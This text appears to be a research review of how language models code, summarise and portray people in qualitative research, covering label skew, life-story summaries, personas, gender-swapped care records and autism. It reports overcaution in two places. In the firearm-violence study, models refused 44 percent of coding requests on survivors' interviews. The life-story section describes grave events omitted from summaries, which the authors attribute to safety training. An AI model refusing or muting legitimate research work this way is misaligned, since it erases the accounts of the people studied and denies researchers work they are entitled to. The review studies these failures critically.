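| Label | Human coders | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing concerns | 50 | 32 to 37 |
| Sharing negative feedback | 4 | 19 to 21 |
| Admitting mistakes | 3 | 1 to 2 |

In the most extreme case, a model used the label "sharing negative feedback" 21 times, 5.25 times as often as people had. By the human standard, at least 17 of those uses must have been wrong, and a reader would think that 18 percent of the remarks were negative feedback rather than 3 percent. Giving the models seven examples of each label hardly changed this for two of them and only partly corrected it for DeepSeek.

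The models overused one rare label and underused another, so they don't simply drop rare labels. Both errors are bad for the few people whom a rare label fits, because overuse hides their cases among false ones and underuse means the model misses them. Each rare category had only three to five quotations, so a single different decision changes the scores considerably, and Alshaikh and colleagues call the scores indicative only. The quotations also came without information about their writers, so the study can't show whether the errors affected some people more than others.

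### Survivors of firearm violence

The worst results concern people describing violence. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 Black men from the Washington, DC area who had survived community firearm violence. Three Black women had coded the interviews, producing 11 final codes. The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, propose their own codes. They ran the models on university servers to protect the transcripts.

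The researchers measured what share of the 11 human codes had a match among the model's codes, and what share of the model's codes matched anything the human coders had found. A program matched codes by similarity of meaning. Over 118 runs with different settings, the models captured 71 percent of the human codes on average, but only 10 percent of the models' codes matched anything the human coders had found. An average run produced about 3,000 codes, so some were bound to match. When the researchers condensed the output of four runs to at most 57 codes each, the share of human codes captured fell to between 0 and 45 percent.

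Some unmatched codes were useful additions, such as "Racial profiling and police bias", which fitted passages about unfair trespassing charges. But one model produced a code for membership of the Bloods gang from passages mainly about injuries and fights. This code imposed a stereotype on the account of a man who had been hurt. In its worst run, the smaller model based codes on the men's use of words such as "get" and "like".

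The models also refused 44 percent of requests on average. The usual reason given was that the violence was too graphic. A racial slur that the men used without hostility almost always led to a refusal, and the models often declined passages about sex or race, both of which the original research had set out to study. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure" and report that the models left out up to 65 percent of some men's accounts. This happened because developers train models to avoid violent and sexual content, not because of what is common in the training text. The safeguard excluded passages in which people were describing what had happened to them.

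The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the men's dialect, the subject they discussed, and the weakness of two very small models. The human coders also knew the research questions, which the researchers withheld from the models to keep them from repeating the questions back. The refusals are the most reliable finding because they don't depend on whose codes were better.

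### Police reports and a patient focus group

Models did much better in two other studies. For *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) used Boston police officers' short reports of encounters with the public. Two people labelled 500 reports for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness, and the researchers settled any disagreements between the two. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o labelled each report ten times. When GPT-4o found no sign of a problem all ten times, the human label was the same in at least 98.9 percent of cases.

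The researchers tested for demographic bias by making 15 versions of each of 100 reports, changing only the stated race and sex. Few of the effects were statistically significant. The largest, for Asian people in one setting of the smallest model, changed the chance of a positive or inconclusive label by 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to detect signs of alcohol dependence when the person was Black, but race and sex otherwise had little effect on its labels.

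This is good evidence that a racial label, on its own, made little difference. But officers wrote the reports, so the models never saw people's own words, and everyone's behaviour stayed the same across the 15 versions. When Relins and colleagues read the smallest model's errors on substance misuse, they noticed that it tended to treat "unusual" behaviour, such as nervousness or erratic actions, as a sign of drug use without other evidence. They didn't count these cases, and they had chosen that model and the substance misuse label because disagreement was high. Still, this is the most direct sign in these studies of a model treating atypical behaviour as a fault, and a test that only swaps race and sex would not reveal it.

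Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, compared models with human analysts who did the same task without seeing the models' results. The text was a two-hour discussion in which seven people with experience of long-term illness considered an AI tool for encouraging physical activity. A panel of three researchers decided which of ten codes applied to each segment. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a coding tool built on ChatGPT then did the same, as did two analysts:

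| | Agreement with the panel | Kappa | Share of the panel's labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts, average | 92.7% | 0.34 | 34% |
| Models, average | 93.5% | 0.34 | 30% |

The models did about as well as the analysts, but both missed roughly two-thirds of the labels the panel had assigned. The analysts, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.42, also disagreed with each other more than the models did.

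When the models and analysts each developed their own codes, only ChatGPT-5 met Hill and colleagues' standard for being no worse than the analysts. The models tended to describe a lack of personal care as a fault in the system's design, whereas the analysts wrote about being treated as an individual. The models were also more literal about support between patients, recognising it mainly when someone mentioned it outright. About 12 percent of the segments the models cited as evidence had a defect, most often that a facilitator, not a patient, had said the words.

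### Why the results differ

The contrast is partly due to different standards of comparison. The kappas that Alshaikh and colleagues regard as limited agreement are about the same as those of the human analysts in the healthcare study. Unless another person does the same task independently, a kappa of 0.35 could mean either a poor coder or codes that are hard to apply.

Agreement also depends on the kind of code. A coder can mostly tell from the text whether a police report mentions homelessness, but has to judge what a speaker meant to tell a concern from a criticism. In the healthcare study, where the speakers and models stayed the same, the models' kappa was 0.45 for concerns about privacy and 0.02 for patients' involvement in design. The analysts' kappa fell slightly more, from 0.64 to 0.15, so the drop does not suggest that interpretive codes are harder for models than for people.

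Unfamiliar speakers are a more specific problem for models. The officers and the patients used fairly standard English, and AI in healthcare is widely discussed, but Hill and colleagues expect models to do worse on more culturally specific or emotionally complex topics. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models. All of them labelled text in African American English differently from text in standard American English when asked whether the tone was professional or angry, or whether the writer seemed educated.

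That is more consistent with the police study than it seems. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback reduced models' explicit racial bias but often strengthened their hidden bias. A model can therefore ignore the word "Black" in an officer's report and still react to the way a Black man talks. The police result is a poor guide to how models code interviews, because transcripts preserve the way people talk.

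Better models help, but how much is uncertain. When Relins and colleagues gave models the same written definitions as the human coders, F1 for mental ill health was below 0.4 with the smallest model and above 0.6 with GPT-4o. Instructions tailored to the smallest model closed most of that gap, so some of its errors came from misapplying the definitions. The skewed labels in the Stack Exchange study came from models released in 2025, so the problem probably did not end with GPT-3.5. The missing experiment is to have the strongest current models code the Rohingya interviews and run the same regression on their errors.

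### What qualitative researchers have seen

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers in the summer of 2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2025). Most were doctoral students at North American universities, and 14 were exploring the use of models, usually ChatGPT, to collect or analyse data.

Researchers who had tried language models for coding mostly complained that the results were bland. One found the codes uninteresting, and another called them too abstract to trust. A label like "family relationships" for Marta's Christmas entry would be accurate but would leave out everything unusual about it. Some researchers also reported distortion. One said that AI often mistakes queer content for hate, and another had received reductive answers about grief among women from different backgrounds. A third had a good experience using a model to search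 millions of comments for a particular, rare kind of harassment before reading the results closely.

Several researchers also feared that models trained mainly on Western text would misread the people they study, and one avoided using the models largely for that reason. The same researcher asked of model-generated codes, "How do I know I haven't missed something that is potentially interesting?" A researcher who reads only the model's codes can't answer that question. Schroeder and colleagues collected opinions and experiences without checking any labels, so their interviews show which errors researchers notice but not how often models make them.

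### When the human labels are wrong

All the comparisons with human labels treat people's judgement as the standard, but that judgement can be unreliable. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) found that, in three sets of apparent model errors, between 66 and 96 percent arose because the human coder had departed from the code's written definition. A coder's background can also affect their judgement. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the example of an older person who, when judging how young people would take the slang word "slay", may rely too much on their own friends.

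A model looks worse than it is when the human labels are inconsistent, and better than it is when it shares the coders' norms. The second problem would also affect a model trained on the labels. If the sociologists in Bangladesh had tended to interpret the way refugees talk as a sign of low ambition, iQual would have learned to do the same. The regression would have shown no bias, because it treats only disagreement with the sociologists as error.

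## What close reading of model descriptions finds

Researchers can also reverse the roles and have people code what models write. A code such as "isolation" is only a word or two, but a paragraph about Marta involves many choices, including which facts to mention, what motive to give her and how to end her story. Close reading means checking those choices against the person's own words, which can catch distortions that accuracy scores miss. The method is slow, so the studies are small, and their results depend on the readers' judgement.

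### Summaries of 154 life stories

For *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had models summarise interviews in which Black and white American adults told their life stories. An interviewer asked each person to imagine their life as a book and go through it chapter by chapter, and their answers averaged about 3,000 words. The interviews aren't public, so the models had not seen them in training.

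Privacy rules limited the researchers to open models on secure hardware, so they used Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model summarized each of 154 interviews five times. The prompt asked for five to seven sentences on how the interviewee finds meaning in life, then a list of the interviewee's core values. The researchers then repeated the process with a sentence added to the prompt that gave the interviewee's race and gender.

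Automatic measures compared the wording and meaning of each summary with the interview. Word lists tracked subjects such as family and work, as well as emotional tone. For a subject, the change from interview to summary was

change = 2 × (summary − interview) / (summary + interview)

If words about family made up 2 percent of an interview and 4 percent of its summary, the change would be 0.67.

Researchers who interpret interviews often publish a positionality statement, which explains how their own background may affect what they see. A white psychologist writing about Black Americans' life stories might mention growing up in a segregated city. A language model has no upbringing, so Subbiah and colleagues instead propose a "positionality portrait", a chart of the statistically significant differences in how a model treats each group's stories.

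The summaries shared about as much wording with the interviews for every group, but how closely they matched the interviews' meaning varied by group. Llama 3B's summaries were closer in meaning for white men than for Black men or women. Llama 8B's were closer for white men than for white women, and Qwen's were least close for Black men. Models process African American English less accurately, which could explain part of this pattern, but not the weaker match for white women.

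The models listed resilience, family and personal growth most often as core values. The prompt may have encouraged this, since asking how someone finds meaning in life invites an uplifting answer. Some of the differences the models found between groups were real. For example, they found faith more often in Black interviewees' stories, and 71 percent of the Black participants described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26 percent of the white participants.

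The extra sentence gives a cleaner test because the interview stays the same. When the prompt identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models listed "self-awareness", "growth" or "personal growth" less often. Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. The portraits cover 20 values for four groups and three models, so with 240 comparisons and a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 12 apparent decreases. An isolated result could easily be one of those, but a similar decrease for the same group in all three models is harder to attribute to chance. Subbiah and colleagues add that many of the significant shifts are small and some of the models may still be good enough to use.

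### What three readers noticed

Three psychology students who worked with these interviews in their own research read eight of them in full. The eight came from two Black men, two Black women, two white men and two white women. Two or three students rated the summaries of each interview. They used a scale from 1 to 4 for accuracy, warmth and how competent the person seemed, and also marked stereotypes. Their average ratings for accuracy were:

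| Model | Black interviewees | White interviewees | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

All three models did worse on men, but only Llama 8B did worse on Black interviewees. The readers found gender stereotypes in 25 to 33 percent of the summaries about men and in 8 to 12 percent of those about women. They found racial stereotypes in 8 to 21 percent of the summaries about Black interviewees and in none about white interviewees. Each percentage is based on only four people, so poor summaries of one person could change it considerably.

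The readers' ratings also conflict with the automatic measures. Llama 8B's summaries were closest in meaning to the interviews for white men, but the readers rated its summaries of men less accurate than those of women. This may be because the eight interviews are not typical of the 154, or because a summary can match an interview's general meaning and still get something important wrong.

In one case, a man described early success at school and a later slide into addiction connected to his family. A model left out the success and wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction. In another, a Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a model turned this into "hatred for white people".

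The readers repeatedly commented that the models omitted or played down grave events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and a summary of another mentioned a father's dramatic murder as a plain fact. One woman spoke in depth about being molested as a child, but her summary didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may be responsible. That would fit the refusals Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues encountered when they used models to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence.

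A published example shows a milder omission. According to a human-written summary, one woman felt so overwhelmed while training for her first job that she didn't take it, and this troubled her for some time. Both her brothers had severe health problems. Llama 8B's much shorter summary goes from school to a successful secretarial career without mentioning either fact, and lists determination and resilience among her themes.

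The readers gave the same rating 58 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was positive or negative, agreement was 74 percent and kappa 0.49. The evidence on omissions is weaker because the readers believed that the models had summarised the entire interviews, when the models had received only the part about life chapters. The researchers dropped two questions about completeness and removed comments about material from other parts of the interviews. They report that complaints about missing or muted events were still common, but give no count.

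Llama 3B's summaries contained the fewest stereotypes, which led Subbiah and colleagues to suggest that larger models may be more biased. But they compared only three models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are too few and too similar in size to establish that.

### What disabled students said about robots

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant as sources of support. The model and a researcher with expertise in disability each sorted the students' remarks into themes. Their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

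Markelius and colleagues then examined six remarks closely, the three where a program found the two codes most similar and the three where it found them least similar. One author rated how well Claude's code was grounded in the remark, how faithful it was to the student's meaning, and whether it risked marginalising the student. These five received a medium or high rating for that risk:

| What the student talked about | Researcher's code | Claude's code | Risk |
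|---|---|---|---|
| Robots might have sexist, racist or ableist views | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination | High |
| Constant hand movements are overwhelming for someone with anxiety | Anxiety could be exacerbated | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users | High |
| The robot listened, but it would be great if it helped with an essay | Sense of being listened to | Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing | High |
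| The robot seemed lifelike but then cut the student off | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking | Medium |
| An encouraging tone and clear options soothed anxiety | Breaks it down | Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety | Medium |

The first row is the most convincing example. Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, so replacing it with "discrimination" in a study of disabled students omits the form of prejudice most likely to affect them. In the third row, Claude's code also loses meaning because it leaves out the experience of being listened to, although the student did ask for practical help.

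The other ratings are more debatable. The author objected that "anxious users" turned a student's own anxiety into a general claim, but the student had said "for someone who has anxiety", and the researcher's code doesn't mention the student either. In the fourth row, Claude recorded the complaint and the researcher didn't. The six remarks were chosen from the extremes, so they can't show how often Claude's codes misrepresent people, and another reader might have preferred some of Claude's codes.

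### Personas built around identity

A model with no interview to work from must invent details about a person, and those details show what it associates with the person's group. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what their average day was like and which values guided their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek 2.5 answered the same questions in the role of people with matching demographics. Each model played each participant four times, given anything from race alone to a profile that included age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

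Close reading suggested that the personas focused on race, while real people wrote about their values, relationships and experiences. Word counts supported this. Black personas used words such as "resilience", "Atlanta" and "jazz" more often than white personas did, and Hispanic personas used "abuela" (grandmother) and "salsa" more often. Real people in every group mostly used words like "work", "people" and "day". Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes one persona, a 50-year-old African American woman who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these topics, but seldom all of them.

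The personas were also flattering. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", meaning praise that still confines people to a stereotype. They use the term "algorithmic othering" for the wider pattern, in which minority identities become highly visible but less authentic.

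The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompts told the models to be, for example, a Black woman, while the survey asked people to describe themselves. Any prompt that names a race will probably draw some attention to it. More information in the prompt helped a little. The researchers measured the difference between the variety within each racial group and the variety in the whole collection. It fell from 0.453 when prompts gave only race to 0.314 when they gave the full profile, still above the 0.105 in people's own answers.

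Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, found a similar pattern for queer personas in open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When they asked Llama 3.1 to play a man and say where he worked, it described an engineer at a factory in a small Midwestern town. When asked to play a queer man, it described a librarian at a community centre who said the centre's inclusiveness mattered to him "as a queer person". Simulated medical conversations with queer patients turned to sexual health or gender transition unusually often. This resembles "trans broken arm syndrome", in which clinicians ask transgender patients about their transition even when they have come about something else.

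The effect depended on the model's role. Another model classified each text by whether it focused more on gender or sexuality than on the setting. In workplace conversations where the tested model played the person, the share of texts classified that way was 27 to 64 percentage points higher for queer people than for others. When the tested model spoke to the person, the difference was 0 to 10 points. Describing someone is closer to speaking to them than to playing them, so persona studies may overstate the problem for descriptions. In medical conversations, however, the difference was 4 to 34 points even when the tested model played the doctor.

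One objection is that these portrayals are realistic, because queer people are more likely to face discrimination at work in many places. Ghosal and colleagues reply that queer people also have routine conversations, and that the models' portrayals of other people cover a wider range of subjects. Whether the models exaggerate depends on how often queer people raise these subjects, and the study had no real conversations to compare with the models' output.

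### Care records with the gender swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides the evidence closest to Marta's care file. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the gender changed. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) were from 2024, and the older BART and T5 served as benchmarks.

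Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. Gemma described men's difficulties more directly. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as "unable to access the community" and the woman as able to manage her daily activities despite problems with mobility and memory. In another, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

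On average, Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms for men, a smaller difference than these examples suggest. Rickman also searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had invented a diagnosis, so the gender differences in diagnoses came mainly from omissions. Omitting delirium is clearly a loss, but with a word like "complex", comparing two summaries only with each other can't show whether Gemma overstated the men's needs or understated the women's.

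Gemma's errors about women made them look more capable than their records did, the opposite effect of the remark about Marta's social isolation. These errors could also harm the women, because councils allocate care according to need.

Social workers already use AI tools that transcribe and summarise conversations. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* on an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. The institute warned that these tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences, according to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. The research on biased summaries mentioned in Social Work Today's account of the study appears to be Rickman's, so the warning about bias isn't independent evidence. LSE, Rickman's university, notes in *AI tools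 risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that it is unclear which models councils use.

### A codebook for normative interpretive bias

These cases suggest six codes that a reader could apply to a model's description of a person. The reader needs the record alongside the description, and should use a code only after finding the passages that justify it. No study has tested the six together, and the examples about Marta are invented:

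| Code and definition | Use the code | Don't use the code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omission of the unusual:** leaving out something that matters to the person and sets them apart | A page about Marta's year covers her job and her sisters but not her Christmas walks | A two-sentence summary leaves out a café she visited once | Supported for grave events, proposed for unusual habits |
| **Replacement by a common motive:** giving a usual reason instead of the person's own | Marta writes that she loves the empty beach, and the model writes that she walks to cope with loneliness | Marta gives loneliness as her reason | Proposed |
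| **Difference described as deficit:** presenting a harmless difference as a fault or symptom | "Marta withdraws from her family at holidays" | Marta writes that she can't face her sisters any more and wants help | Single cases |
| **Forced happy ending:** adding growth, peace or reconciliation that the record doesn't contain | Marta's diary ends in the middle of a quarrel with her employer, and the model writes that it made her stronger | Marta writes that the quarrel taught her to speak up | Supported as a general positive slant |
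| **Explanation by identity:** attributing behaviour to group membership without evidence | "As a woman in her fifties, Marta values her independence" | Marta makes this connection herself | Supported for invented personas |
| **Exaggeration:** making a trait stronger or more general than the record does | "Marta avoids people", based on one day a year | Marta writes that she avoids people whenever she can | Supported for personas, single cases for real people |

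The evidence for omission concerns painful events more than rare ones. Many people lose a brother, so leaving out a brother's death doesn't show that a model drops what is unusual. The idea that models replace a person's motive with a more common one has the least support. In the closest case, the student's appreciation of being listened to was replaced with an interest in practical tasks, but the student had mentioned both. The remark about "hatred for white people" presented limited contact as hostility, so it is an example of both deficit and exaggeration.

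A positive slant may also be a flattening of emotion. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of 3,353 human stories to the same model at four stages of its training and compared its continuations with the originals. As training progressed, the continuations contained less conflict, surprise and curiosity and more neutral sentences. The study used fiction, but its results resemble the summary that mentioned a father's murder as a plain fact. None of the six codes quite fits that summary, because it included the murder and added no happy ending, so a seventh code for muted emotion may be necessary.

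Some passages need two codes. The summary of the man with an addiction, for example, left out his early success and exaggerated how much of his life the addiction had taken up. Readers should also note whether the errors make the person seem more ordinary, more troubled or more admirable than the record does.

### Unusual behaviour or demographic identity

Nearly all the systematic comparisons in these studies group people by race, gender or sexuality, and none groups them by how unusually they behave. Two experiments show that identity alone can affect a description. Adding one sentence about race and gender changed the values that models identified in the same life story. Swapping the gender in a care record changed how Gemma summarised it, though Llama 3 passed the same test. The persona studies also concern identity, since the models had little or no information about how the people they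 were playing behaved.

The individual cases are harder to classify. A brother's death, childhood abuse or a slide into addiction can happen in any demographic group, and Subbiah and colleagues don't report whether models omitted such events more often for some groups than for others. These cases suggest that models have trouble with lives that don't fit a tidy, positive story. If so, this could also affect people who belong to the majority in every census category.

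To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people with ordinary and unusual lives from the same demographic groups. For example, readers could check descriptions of Marta against her diary, then do the same for a neighbour of the same age and background who spends Christmas with relatives. If the six codes appeared more often in Marta's descriptions, her behaviour would be the more likely cause.

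### Whether coders find what they expect

Readers who are looking for bias may see it in ambiguous sentences. The psychology students knew that models had written the summaries, and one of their questions was directly about stereotypes. Their misunderstanding about the interviews led them to note omissions of material that the models had never seen, which shows how much a belief about the source can matter. In the robot study, the author who rated Claude's codes could see which codes came from the model.

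Ghosal and colleagues read a small sample of texts, turned the themes they noticed into yes-or-no questions, and had Llama 3.1 answer them for the whole collection. This method can show how common those themes are, but it can't reveal patterns the researchers missed. Their other analysis is less open to this problem because they had the model list each text's topics without suggesting any. In most settings, the topics for queer people differed from those for other people by more than expected by chance.

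*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) offers direct evidence that readers rely on expectations. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each persona. They took robotic language as a sign of AI, and grammatical errors and personal details as signs of a human author. They often attributed likeable, realistic AI-written personas to people. A reader with such expectations might see a flat sentence as a distortion if a model wrote it and as plain style if a person did.

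None of these studies ran the obvious check, which is to mix in summaries that people wrote of the same interviews, at the same length, and hide who wrote which. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the models left out the brother's death because of something particular to them or because anyone who condenses a life into seven sentences has to leave out a lot.

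## Autistic people as a test case

Most studies of how language models misrepresent people group them by race or gender, which reveal little about how anyone behaves. Autism is a more direct test because clinicians diagnose it from a person's behaviour and communication. Many autistic people speak directly, take words literally and give few of the social signals others expect. Researchers have studied how non-autistic people misread this behaviour, so they know which mistakes to look for in a language model.

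However, autism is also a label, and a researcher who adds the word "autistic" to a prompt learns how a model reacts to the word, which may differ from how it interprets an autistic person's behaviour. Most studies test either the beliefs about autism that models express or how well they imitate autistic people. Few give a model something an autistic person wrote and check whether it interprets the person's meaning correctly, as a chatbot must when it reads a diary.

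### The double empathy problem

Suppose someone asks an autistic colleague, "Can you open the window?" The colleague takes this as a question about ability, says "Yes" and stays seated. The person who asked may find the answer rude. Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) give this example in *NeuroBridge*, which describes a program they built to teach non-autistic people about such misunderstandings. In another example, an autistic person says "I don't like your idea at all" as a neutral opinion, and the listener hears harsh criticism.

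Early research blamed communication breakdowns between autistic and non-autistic people on the autistic person's lack of social skill. Milton, an autistic researcher, instead proposed that the two people have different styles of communication and each misreads the other. He called this the double empathy problem.

Two kinds of evidence support it. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which non-autistic people struggled to recognise autistic people's facial expressions and work out their thoughts or intentions. According to *NeuroWise* (2026), conversations between autistic people typically go more smoothly than conversations between autistic and non-autistic people. If the difficulty lay entirely with autistic people, conversations between them should go worst.

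Autistic people may still want help with communication. When autistic people, carers and clinicians ranked research priorities, they put better support for language and communication second, after mental health.

The theory is a reason to expect similar errors from language models, since most of the people who write their training text and rate their answers aren't autistic. A model could learn to interpret people the way the majority does. Non-autistic raters might then approve its misreadings because they would have made the same ones.

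### Research that compares autistic people with a norm

Research papers are another place where a model could pick up a one-sided view. Reynolds, Benders and Verhagen (2026), in *Comparing to a Neurotypical Norm Is Normal in Autistic Language and Communication Research*, reviewed 249 studies from 2023. Of these, 123 (49 percent) compared autistic people with a neurotypical group, meaning people whose minds work in the way society treats as standard. The share rose to 75 percent when the reviewers left out tests of interventions and studies that included people with an intellectual disability or with little or no speech.

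For 94 of the 123 comparisons, the researchers stated in advance what they expected to find. They predicted that the autistic group would do worse in 56 of those (60 percent) and better in only four. For the rest, they expected a mixed result or thought that something other than autism would determine it.

Comparing two groups is reasonable in itself, and researchers have to do it to study misunderstanding between them. Some predictions that autistic people would perform worse may also have been correct. But a model that learns from this literature will often be trained on text that presents autistic communication as a score below someone else's. Niederlohmann's concern about clinical labels applies here too, although nobody in these studies traced a model's output back to such papers.

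### Beliefs about autism

In early work on word associations, Brandsen and colleagues showed that models had learned stereotypes about autism, but their results did not show how a chatbot would answer an autistic person.

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, tested beliefs more directly. They gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Eighteen of the statements were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts. They report error rates of 36.2 percent for people, 41.6 percent for GPT-4, 44.1 percent for Claude and 48.7 percent for Gemini. People did better on myths about autistic people's feelings and abilities, while the models did better on claims that science has plainly refuted, such as that screen use causes autism.

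The headline comparison is unreliable because the human figure doesn't match the study's tables. On average, 22 percent of participants agreed with each myth and 27 percent failed to agree with each fact, which gives an error rate of about 24 percent, not the reported 36.2 percent. The description of the method also doesn't make clear whether the average counted agreement with true statements as well as false ones. If it did, someone who answered everything correctly would score 10 out of 28, or 36 percent. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel don't publish the models' answers to each statement, so readers can't recalculate the models' error rates.

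Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* They collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They began with 12 stereotypes, such as the belief that autistic people are introverted, and wrote a dilemma for each. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The models then wrote variations on each dilemma.

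The researchers made two comparisons. In the first, the user claimed either a stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, or its opposite, which confirmed that the trait affected the model's advice on the dilemma. In the second, the user either mentioned being autistic or didn't. If mentioning autism shifted the advice in the same direction as claiming the trait, the model was treating the diagnosis as if the user had claimed the trait.

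For four of the 12 stereotypes, most models changed their advice when users mentioned autism. They more often advised these users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. Of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found such advice affirming, while others called it infantilising and feared that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs.

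Going home may be good advice for someone who finds bars exhausting, but a diagnosis alone doesn't show whether this user does. As with a guess made in ignorance, the model fills in missing information, but it uses a stereotype of autistic people instead of the average person. This may make the user seem further from the average than they are, rather than closer to it.

### Imitations of autistic people

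Park, Beltran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play four college students who had to finish a group assignment in an afternoon. In each of 120 runs, one of the four was autistic, and each student had that role equally often. The researchers made a student autistic by adding the word "autistic" to a short description and telling the other characters. After each conversation, the researchers questioned the two characters who had taken part.

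When the question didn't mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with autistic partners 58 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for non-autistic partners. Other questions asked directly about the effect of the partner being autistic or not:

| | Non-autistic characters, about an autistic partner | Autistic characters, about a non-autistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the partner differently for this reason | 77% | 39% |
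| Had difficulties for this reason | 35% | 76% |

The model therefore showed the autistic characters doing most of the struggling and the others doing most of the adapting. Its explanations followed the same pattern. One described a considerate approach as "often necessary when communicating with someone on the autism spectrum". Another suggested that a messy table with coffee cups might overwhelm the autistic student, a concern that never appeared for anyone else. Park, Beltran and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

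One character's description included the word "independent", but when she was the autistic student, the model still wrote about the others' patience and their efforts to make her feel included. This is closer to overriding evidence than the advice study's result, but the evidence was a single word about an invented person.

Some of the questions encouraged these answers by asking about difficulties "because of" autism. The comparison between 58 and 43 percent is more convincing because that question was neutral, although the characters still knew who was autistic. The study also had no real groups for comparison. Autistic students may well have more difficulty than others in mixed groups, so the figures don't measure how far the model exaggerated. The one-sided duty to adapt departs more clearly from the double empathy problem, which implies that both sides should adjust.

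*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that affects many persona studies. If a model rewrites a sentence in an autistic person's voice and the result sounds blander, the persona may be responsible, or the model may make everything it rewrites blander. To separate these effects, the researchers had models rewrite each of 2,120 Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so a systematic difference between the versions should come from the persona.

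The main results use 13,274 pairs of rewrites by seven open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters:

| Measure | Difference between the personas |
|---|---|
| Words shared with the original, from 0 to 1 | 0.019 lower for the autistic persona |
| Similarity in meaning to the original | 0.001, not statistically significant |
| Shift towards positive emotion, from −1 to 1 | 0.010 larger for the autistic persona |

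Both versions were about 0.30 more positive than the originals, so rewriting changed the tone roughly 30 times as much as the choice of persona did. Researchers who tested only the autistic persona could have mistaken the whole shift for a stereotype of autistic people.

Even the small difference in wording is hard to interpret, because many outputs weren't rewrites. For the autistic persona, Mistral NeMo produced a heading with nothing after it, but it paraphrased the same sentences for the neurotypical persona. Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model often described the task without doing it. The prompts also told the models to save their work in a spreadsheet, which may have contributed to these failures. Some difference would be reasonable anyway, because the sentences came from a collection about prejudice, and an autistic person addressing other autistic people would be unlikely to repeat an insult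 against them word for word.

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues blame safety training for what they call a deep representational gap. The failures they describe are real, but they didn't compare the same models before and after safety training, and no autistic readers judged whether the rewrites sounded authentic. The results show that some small models fail at the rewriting task more often when the prompt mentions autism.

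### Interpreting what autistic people write

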